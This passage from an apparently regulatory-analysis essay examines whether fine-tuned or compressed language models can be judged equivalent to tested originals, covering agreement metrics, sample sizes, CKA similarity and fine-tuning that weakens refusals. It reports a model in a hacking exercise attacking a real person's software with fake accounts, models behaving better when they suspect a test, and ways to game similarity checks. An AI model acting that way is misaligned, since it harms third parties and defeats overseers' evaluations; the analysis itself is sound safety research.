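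The correction for chance matters because accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 900 out of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and the evaluator counts only their chosen answers. If they make the same 100 mistakes, CAPA is 1. If they share 50 mistakes, they differ on 100 questions, and CAPA falls to 0.46 even though they agree 90 per cent of the time. If their errors do not overlap, they differ on 200 questions and agree 80 per cent of the time. This is slightly below the 81.3 per cent expected by chance, so CAPA is about −0.07.

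Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a modified model could count as distinct if its CAPA falls below a fixed threshold. But the full version of CAPA also depends on how confident the models are, so even an exact copy can score low. If a model always gives 70 per cent probability to the correct option and 10 per cent to each of three others, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The chance agreement is also 0.52, so the copy has a CAPA of 0. Real models are more confident in some answers than others, which raises the score, but a copy of an uncertain model could still fall below a strict threshold and count as distinct. The evaluator could avoid this by counting only the chosen answers, or by using the reference model's CAPA with itself as the benchmark.

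### When the two measures disagree

A candidate can have exactly the same profile as the reference and still have a low CAPA, if it is equally good at each level of difficulty but gets different questions right. The more worrying case for a regulator is a candidate that gives the same answers as the reference up to a certain difficulty, then solves most of the problems at the next level, which the reference could not. CAPA stays high because few answers have changed, even though the candidate has gained a whole level of ability.

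Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles to question-by-question comparison, which depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picks. General-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks, and covering them all would take an impractically large set of benchmarks. Profiles have also predicted performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and evaluators can reuse the tests that determine whether a model is general-purpose.

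These are good reasons for Pacchiardi and colleagues' purpose, which is to decide whether a model has changed broadly enough to be a new one. Safety review often concerns narrow changes, and they accept that comparing individual answers is better for finding those. They also say propensities could be added to the profile, but leave this for future work.

### Testing for any difference at all

An evaluator can also test whether two models' outputs could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this using only the models' text. The evaluator collects several completions of the same prompts from each model and counts how often two completions have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If completions from different models match less often than completions from the same model, the models probably differ. To see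 whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and counts how often a gap that large appears.

The test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantisation when it used an average of ten completions for each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced different outputs from the published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

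Another test, in *You've Changed* (2025), compares how often linguistic features occur in the two models' writing. A test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), measures how highly the reference model would have ranked the words the other model chose.

A regulator could use such tests to check that a company is still serving the model that evaluators examined. They are less useful for deciding whether a changed model deserves lighter review, because they detect harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on code, and after only 42 training steps the test could usually detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Given enough samples, the contract model from the first section would almost certainly fail the test too, whether or not it had become more dangerous.

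Passing would not show much either. A candidate that differed from the reference only on questions about pathogens could easily pass a test based on Wikipedia articles. As with biosimilars, failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence.

### Equal scores, different answers

Two models can get similar test scores but answer individual questions differently, even when one is a compressed copy meant to behave like the other. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) used seven standard tasks to compare models with copies compressed by quantisation. Accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

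The two kinds of change cancel out even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so the small errors introduced by rounding are more likely to change those answers, sometimes to the correct option. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, but each is less likely to change.

Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Typically, the share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong was about five times the difference in their accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that converting image models to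 lower precision changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of their decisions even where accuracy was preserved.

Some of these changes matter in practice. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many changed answers did significantly worse than the originals in a test of open-ended conversation, although their multiple-choice scores were about the same.

A model's refusals can also change. Suppose a model and its quantised copy each comply with 2 per cent of harmful requests, but not the same ones. The overall rate is the same, but a filter the developer built around the original's known weaknesses would miss the copy's new ones. If refusals behave like test answers, borderline refusals are the most likely to change.

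An evaluator with access to the models' output probabilities can estimate how many decisions will change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities for each possible next word. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of top choices that changed was close to this figure, with a median ratio of 1.05. The estimate is useful, but it doesn't show which of the changed decisions are dangerous.

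### What it costs to prove similarity

Suppose the reference complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and the developer wants to show that the candidate's rate is within one percentage point of that. The developer can use the same pair of tests as for biosimilars, again with a 5 per cent risk of error in each. If the two rates are really equal, and the developer wants a 90 per cent chance of passing both tests, the number of prompts for each model is:

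n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 4,200

The first 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk of error, and the second from the 90 per cent chance of passing. Halving the margin to half a point would quadruple the number of prompts needed to about 17,000. The prompts must also be independent, so 4,200 rewordings of the same few requests would not be enough. Singh's simpler formula gives about 3,360, but with that many prompts a truly equal model would pass only about 80 per cent of the time.

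The developer can use far fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones and looking only at where the models differ. If one model complies and the other refuses on 1 per cent of prompts, about 1,100 prompts are enough. Singh found that pairing typically cuts the number needed to about a quarter. The evaluator must also score both models in the same way. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the software that extracts the final answer raised a model's maths score from 23 to 57 per cent on the same outputs.

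A developer can instead test the candidate on its own. If its true rate is 2 per cent, showing that the rate is below 3 per cent takes about 2,100 prompts, with the same error risk and chance of success. That is about as many runs as the paired comparison needs for both models together, and a quarter of what the unpaired comparison needs. Developers who have kept the reference model's answers to the same prompts can halve the number of runs in the paired comparison, but the gain is modest and the result is less direct than testing the candidate alone.

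Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. If a model fails in none of n trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a model with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through all n without failing. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a rate of 1 in 10,000 has not doubled would take more than 200,000 independent prompts per model.

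This many trials may be feasible for automated tests, but developers have the least reason to skip those. Nobody could run thousands of trials of the slower tests by human experts. To skip the expert tests, a developer would have to argue that models with similar results on automated tests would also have similar results on expert ones, and equal scores on the automated tests cannot show this by themselves.

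Developers rarely provide this kind of proof even for modest claims. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance.

### Behaviour outside the test

Models with matching test scores may perform differently under new conditions, because training can produce many different solutions that work equally well on the test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, where they fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

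On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tried harder cases, using pairs of sentences with the same words but with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these cases, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Relying on shared words works well on the standard test, so that test could not reveal how heavily each model depended on this strategy.

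Today's models are far more capable, but the same problem appears when they act instead of answering questions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

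Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools, so that no model could do real harm. They restarted the task just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person who was not part of the exercise. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the situation.

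Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of additions, although when asked, it mostly answered that attacking would harm a real person. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The other models show why comparing answers is risky. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 both consistently said that the attack would cause harm, but when the task resumed, Opus 4.8 often attacked and Opus 5.5 never did. An evaluator who compared only their answers to that question would have judged the two models nearly identical.

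Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unauthorised target in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it often ran out of room for its long reasoning before the scenario finished. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to assume that Mythos 5 would behave like Opus 4.8. The drop between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also shows that behaviour can change greatly even when the version number barely does.

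### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models may have improved less than these figures suggest. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models mentioned this far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

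The newer models' stated reasons for holding back are mildly encouraging. They mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspected it was being tested might give the same good reasons.

Test awareness can distort a comparison. Suppose the reference model never suspects a test and misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs. The candidate suspects a test in 95 per cent of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 40 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate is also 2 per cent (0.05 × 40 per cent). The two models would pass the 4,200-prompt comparison, yet the candidate could be twenty times as likely to misbehave in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Running more prompts would not correct this, because both measured rates would stay at about 2 per cent.

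Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes its target is fake may attack more readily than it would in real life. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of the simulated scenarios, but stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such behaviour seriously, because in the original incident Mythos 5 insisted that a real person was simulated.

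Evaluators should report how often each model suspected it was being tested, and treat a large difference as a reason against lighter review. Even this may miss suspicions that a model doesn't express. Anthropic has looked for these using tools that inspect a model's internals. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, by this method, test awareness influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which someone comparing the two versions would need to know.

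### What a capability ceiling covers

Some of these problems matter less if the developer claims only that the candidate is no more capable than the reference, a claim close to the EU's benchmark condition. This claim is most useful for misuse risks, provided that the developer checks each dangerous skill separately and the candidate is not underperforming on the tests.

A candidate model can increase what a malicious user can do even if its average score only equals the reference model's. In the earlier example, where the two models each score 90 per cent with no shared errors, a user who can consult both and tell which answer is right gets every question right. If the questions were steps in making a pathogen, the candidate could supply the steps that the reference got wrong. A regulator could check for this by looking at the dangerous questions that the candidate answers correctly and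 the reference does not, instead of comparing only the total scores.

The claim is much weaker evidence about propensities. A less capable model may do less damage when it misbehaves, and the AISI results suggest that ability sometimes limits bad behaviour. In the simulated scenarios, the attack rate rose from 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, so it might attack an easier target. Greater ability also does not explain all of the bad behaviour. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments for treating a real person as simulated than any other model in the replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its training may have rewarded finishing the task too strongly.

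Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without adding any ability, so evidence about propensities has to come from sources other than ability tests, including observation of the new model on long tasks with tools.

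## Similar internal representations

Evaluators can only test inputs that somebody has thought of, and a model may behave better than usual when an input looks like a test. Comparing two models' activations might avoid both problems. If the candidate processes ordinary inputs the same way as the reference, it may also respond the same way to inputs that nobody has tried. The developer of the contract model could then give the regulator a single number for representational similarity, such as 0.99 out of 1, as evidence that little has changed.

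### Turning activations into a score

The evaluator runs the same inputs through both models and records a table of activations at one layer of each, X for the reference and Y for the candidate. The evaluator then centres the tables by subtracting each column's average, which leaves only the differences between inputs.

Linear CKA, the usual version of centred kernel alignment, is:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

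YᵀX is a table of how strongly each activation in the candidate rises and falls with each activation in the reference. XᵀX and YᵀY are the same kind of table for pairs of activations within each model. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how much the two models' activations vary together, and the bottom rescales the result so that identical activations score 1.

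Multiplying all of one model's activations by the same number, reordering them or rotating them doesn't change the CKA score. The two models can also have different numbers of activations, so an evaluator can compare models of different designs. But a model's later layers depend on the exact axes of the activations they receive. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that a rotated copy of a layer's activations gets a perfect score even though the rest of the network may perform very badly on it.

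The score also depends on the evaluator's choices. A language model produces activations for every token (a word or part of a word), but many studies record only those for the last token of the input. Two models with 36 layers each have 1,296 pairs of layers, so the evaluator has to decide which pairs to compare and how to summarise the results. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) averaged CKA over all pairs of layers. Microsoft's phi-4 then scored only 0.92 against itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. When they instead matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, every model scored 1 against itself.

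The CKA score also depends on the number of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated activations get a positive score, which grows with the number of activations per input (D) relative to the number of inputs (N). For purely random activations, the expected score is roughly D / (N + D), so 4,000 activations and 1,000 inputs would give 0.8. The effect is smaller in real models because their activations overlap a good deal, but a developer could still raise the score by using fewer inputs.

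Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs, so that the rows no longer match, and recalculating the score each time. They set a cut-off that nearly all the shuffled scores fall below, then measure how far the real score exceeds it, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If the cut-off is 0.8 and the real score is 0.9, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. This shows whether two models are more alike than would be expected by chance, but a regulator comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy already knows that they are. The regulator needs to know how large a drop in similarity matters, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning.

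### A near-perfect score with the refusals gone

Suppose a layer has just two uncorrelated features, or patterns of activation that carry information. One tracks the topic of a request and has a variance of 100 across the test inputs. The other governs whether the model refuses and has a variance of 1. The candidate keeps the topic feature unchanged but loses the refusal feature completely.

The number of inputs cancels out, which leaves:

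- ‖YᵀX‖² = 100² = 10,000
- ‖XᵀX‖ = √(100² + 1²) = √10,001
- ‖YᵀY‖ = 100

CKA is therefore 10,000 / (100 × √10,001) = 100 / √10,001, or about 0.99995, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the candidate no longer refuses anything.

This happens because CKA squares the variances. A feature with a hundredth of the variance gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. Even if the refusal feature had a variance of 10, losing it would lower the score only to 0.995. CKA gives no extra weight to features that matter for safety.

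The evaluator can make CKA more sensitive to the loss of a feature by choosing inputs on which that feature varies more. Suppose the refusal feature has a value of 20 for harmful requests and 0 for all others. If one request in 400 is harmful, the feature's variance is about 1, as in the example. If half the requests are harmful, its variance is 100, and losing it lowers CKA to 0.71, even though the model has changed in the same way in both cases. However, the evaluator has to know which property to look for. A set of harmful requests might do little to reveal the loss of a feature that keeps the model honest.

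A similarity score measured on one set of inputs may also not hold for another. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), how well a score carries over depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their design or size.

### Neighbours, rotations and stitching

Other measures have different weaknesses. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs each model places close together. For each input, the evaluator finds the k other inputs (typically ten) with the most similar activations, separately in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Unrelated models score about k / (N − 1) on N inputs, or about 1 per cent with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, so model width inflates this score much less than it inflates CKA.

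Neighbour overlap can detect small features that CKA misses. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, if both features were normally distributed, losing the small one would replace more than half of the ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,000 inputs. But if the refusal feature is 0 for all except a few harmful requests, losing it barely lowers the overlap, because nearly all inputs keep their neighbours.

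Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It uses the variances without squaring them, so the candidate that lost its refusal feature would score about 0.995. That is much further below 1 than its CKA score, but few regulators would be alarmed by it.

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. The evaluator joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other, trains a small connector between them and measures how well the combined model performs. If the candidate's early layers have lost the information needed for refusals, the reference's later layers cannot recover it, and the combined model should refuse less often. Joining the reference's early layers to the candidate's later layers might not reveal the loss. Stitching also requires extra training for each pair of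 layers. To learn about refusals, evaluators would have to test the combined model on harmful requests, so they might as well run that test on the candidate itself.

Stitching and CKA can also disagree. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* reports well-performing stitches in which CKA dropped considerably.

### The same function from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that what a network does and how it represents its inputs can vary independently. Their proof covers two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies the input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second table W₂ to get the output:

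output = W₂W₁x

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ applies an invertible transformation Q after the first step and undoes it in the second. This changes the hidden activations but keeps the output the same for every input.

For example, in a hidden layer with 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, multiplying one feature by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's answers exactly the same. However, CKA between the old and new hidden layers is about 0.10.

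Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that solve a given task in such a network, and show that the hidden activations can take almost any form. In one solution, they arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the network's behaviour but leaves its hidden activations unchanged.

They also tried this with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

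Trained networks do not usually have such arbitrary internal representations, and Braun and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Among networks that solve the task equally well, those that lose the least accuracy when random noise disturbs their weights all represent the similarities between inputs in the same way. Comparing the representations of these networks therefore gives some information about their function. Training methods that favour small weights may produce networks of this kind. Resistance to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not ensure that networks represent these similarities in the same way.

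Two models can have nearly the same outputs but dissimilar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves this for a family of models that includes standard language models. It measures the gap between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the proof, both models become more and more certain of the same answers, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the representations remain dissimilar. The paper also defines a stricter distance between outputs, and models that are close by that distance do have similar representations. Behavioural evidence can therefore reveal something about a model's internals, but the usual ways of comparing outputs may not be strict enough to show that two models have similar representations.

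People can exploit this independence. In an experiment described by Klabunde and colleagues, researchers took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input far from the rest in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to tell apart as before. The researchers could also adjust several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while barely changing the model's behavior. If a regulator made CKA a legal test, a developer could train a model to pass it. In theory, someone could even plant differences in a model that no practical inspection would find.

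### Are capable models converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that AI models increasingly represent the world in the same way. As vision and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar. Huh and colleagues think the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

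If capable models converge on similar internal representations, a regulator might hope that evidence about one would apply to the next, even if different companies built them. But convergence would also make a similarity score less useful, because if nearly all capable models scored highly against one another, a high score could not distinguish a safe new model from a dangerous one.

The evidence for convergence depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Similarity measured by CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, which fell to 0.45 after they corrected for chance. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian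 representation hypothesis.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. Gröger and colleagues took the best match among all pairs of layers, and the score such a search produces by chance differs from model to model. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They consider global convergence an open question. They also explain that neighbour overlap falls with more inputs because each input's ten nearest neighbours are then closer to it, so the models' representations have to match in finer detail.

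*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects, on more philosophical grounds, that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared representation of reality.

Safety often depends on fine distinctions. A request for the history of a poison and a request for instructions to make it are close in topic, but a model should treat them very differently. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured agreement at different scales across 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with the distances in another. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among each sentence's closest neighbours (the nearest 0.5 per cent of the set). This is compatible with the results of Gröger and colleagues, who studied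 how agreement changes as models improve rather than how high it is.

Wu and Khosla also gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. Swapping the roles in a sentence such as "The president advised the doctor" barely reduced the correlation. Changing the negation, as in "nobody is riding" versus "a person is riding", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. Giving both models lists of made-up words still produced a correlation of 0.31. Much of a fairly high correlation can therefore come from shared vocabulary or from features of text unrelated to meaning.

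### Similar activations and different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar activations also reason alike. They gave 14 language models (91 pairs) 800 questions on maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. CKA, a measure of how similar two models' activations are, averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. These models process a question similarly at first but arrive at their answers differently, so an evaluator who compared only the early layers would overestimate how similar the models are.

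CKA was also higher on questions where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). Some of this difference may be an artefact, because the groups of questions differed in size and a smaller set tends to raise the score. Usama and Chang found higher CKA on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and these two groups were about the same size. Maths was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a maths problem correctly.

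Models with random weights had more similar internal representations (0.864) than trained models (0.612), and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. So part of any similarity score comes from the design that most language models share. When a candidate has the same architecture as its reference, a regulator should subtract that part before counting the score in favour of lighter review.

A model's activations may also contain information that the model barely uses. A classifier trained to predict when one model would answer correctly was right 66 per cent of the time on other models, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed that information from a model's activations, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of its answers changed.

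The best evidence in favour of representational similarity comes from Potter and colleagues, who paired 23 language models in every combination, including each model with itself. The 276 pairs played four games of cooperation and did four creative tasks together. In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave its partner a one-word hint to guess it from. The most similar pairs guessed about 66 per cent more words than the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing money, but produced less varied stories and poems.

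CKA similarity reflects something about models that their names and specifications do not. It still predicted the results after Potter and colleagues allowed for differences in size and for whether the two models belonged to the same family or shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The same was true in a separate analysis that allowed for differences in general ability. The lowest CKA score was between two members of the same family, Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

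Potter and colleagues show that pairs with higher scores cooperate better on average, but individual pairs may not follow that trend. They did not test whether two similar models share the same dangerous abilities or refuse the same requests, which a regulator would need to predict. The link between similarity and cooperation was also strongest in the early layers, which Potter and colleagues connect with basic word meanings, whereas Usama and Chang found that models differ most in the later layers.

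### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

These experiments mostly compare models with separate origins, whereas the contract model is a fine-tuned copy of its reference. A few studies have measured both activations and refusals before and after this kind of fine-tuning.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of maths, code and general reasoning. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 10 per cent of harmful requests before the training and 20.3 per cent afterwards. On those requests, CKA, which measures the similarity of internal representations, was 0.999 between the old and new versions in the first layer and 0.459 in the last. The average over all 36 layers was about 0.85, but a developer could truthfully report 0.999 by choosing the first layer.

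The low score in the last layer is not a clear warning either, because it was almost as low on harmless requests (0.472). Most of the change there probably had little to do with safety. The larger, 7-billion-parameter model changed less by CKA (0.674 in its last layer), but its rate of harmful answers rose slightly more, from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent.

Comparing CKA on harmful and harmless requests was more useful. In one of the smaller model's later layers, it was 0.819 on harmful requests and 0.920 on harmless ones, so the activations had changed more than twice as much on the harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues used this difference to find the layers involved in refusing, then restored the larger model's refusals by limiting how much those layers could change during training.

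The evaluator also has to read the activations at the right point in the input. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Even so, 84 of the versions complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's activations, then applied the same probe to each fine-tuned version.

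At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last formatting token, just before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in versions with weakened refusals and 87 per cent in the others. An evaluator who used the probe only at the end of the request would have found nothing wrong with any version.

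At that formatting token, the more a version's harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals had less separation left than every version without weakened refusals. So a comparison of internal representations can track a change in safety very well when it measures the right property at the right place.

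But no single cut-off would work for all the models. One version of Qwen3-32B kept 76 per cent of the separation although its refusals had weakened, while a Gemma version whose refusals had not weakened kept only 42 per cent. An unrelated probe for the length of the request also got worse at this token, so some decline there is normal. Cao and colleagues could interpret the numbers only because they had also tested how often each version refused.

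A large internal change can accompany stronger refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks in a row while trying to preserve their refusals. They tracked each model's refusal direction, a pattern of activation that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and that earlier researchers had linked to refusing. Training the Mistral model on examples of refusals moved this direction further from the original than training it to imitate its original outputs did. But the examples reduced its rate of harmful answers by 51 percentage points relative to the original, while imitation reduced it by only 5. The examples also made the model refuse far more harmless requests that looked suspicious. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the refusal direction is not a reliable sign of safe behaviour.

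### What a score can support

Two identical models score 1 at every layer if the evaluator compares each layer with its counterpart, so a score clearly below 1 proves that the models differ. It doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse. A low score is still more informative than a high one, because even a score just below 1 doesn't show that the difference is harmless.

A low similarity score is useful as a warning. If the developer says that training on contracts affected only legal language, but the model's activations on chemistry questions have shifted as much as those on contracts, the regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation and more tests. The warning is most useful for a copy or a lightly modified version, because the evaluator expects a high score. A model from a separate pretraining run may score low only because it solves the same tasks in another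 way.

A high similarity score could justify a lighter review only if there were also the record of tested pairs that the third premise requires. Researchers have just begun to examine how well these scores track behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) evaluates each measure by how well it ranks differences in models' behaviour. Orthogonal Procrustes, one of the measures, did well on most of the paper's tasks, but these cover only a handful of behaviours and kinds of model variation. Klabunde and colleagues report that no measure was consistently best in tests of this kind.

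If the contract model scored 0.99, the evaluator could conclude that the largest patterns of activation had barely changed for the inputs and layers compared. That might help the evaluator decide which tests to run first, but it would not justify dropping the tests for refusals, deception or dangerous knowledge, because any of these could depend on a feature too small to affect the score.

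## Shared origin and small changes to a model

The developer of the contract model could drop the similarity score and argue more simply that it made only small changes to a tested model, so the risks should be nearly the same. But unlike a drug maker changing its manufacturing process, the developer intended to change the product itself.

### Three meanings of "small"

A change to a model can be small in the sense that it takes little compute, moves the weights only slightly, or uses narrow training data.

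Fine-tuning all the weights costs about as much per token as pretraining does, so only the amount of data matters:

fine-tuning compute / pretraining compute ≈ fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

If a developer pretrains a reference model on 10 trillion tokens and then fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens of contracts, the fine-tuning takes about 1/500,000 as much compute as the pretraining.

To measure distance, an evaluator subtracts the old weights from the new ones and compares the size of the difference with the size of the original:

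relative drift = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

This treats all weights alike, although some matter much more than others. Rounding a model's weights to compress it changes many of its answers but hardly affects its accuracy.

There is no formula for how narrow a set of training data is. A set of contracts covers a single subject, but it also has a language, a format, a typical length and an attitude towards the client, and a model can learn from any of these.

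### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that a little training can undo a model's refusals. For less than $0.20, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to do this, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 also gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers.

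Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on the same two collections, with any safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each pass through the data. Together with a further experiment, this gave them 150 versions. In every case, training on the two collections made the models fulfil substantially more of 440 unsafe requests.

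How many more requests the models fulfilled depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds produced models that fulfilled 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, though some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers. So if a developer tests one model and releases another trained the same way, the test result may not apply to the released one. A developer who reports only the safest result from five seeds will make the training method look safer than it is.

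When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance with harmful requests rose much less. This suggests that most of the increase seen with other answers comes from their new content or style, not from the fine-tuning process itself.

The language of the fine-tuning data can also affect a model's safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version, including the English original. The 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 fulfilled 30 per cent of unsafe English requests before fine-tuning, 66 per cent after training in English, 72 per cent after training in Portuguese and 77 per cent after training in Hindi. The 4-billion-weight version fulfilled about as many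 unsafe English requests after training in English as before, but training in Portuguese quadrupled the number of unsafe Portuguese requests it fulfilled.

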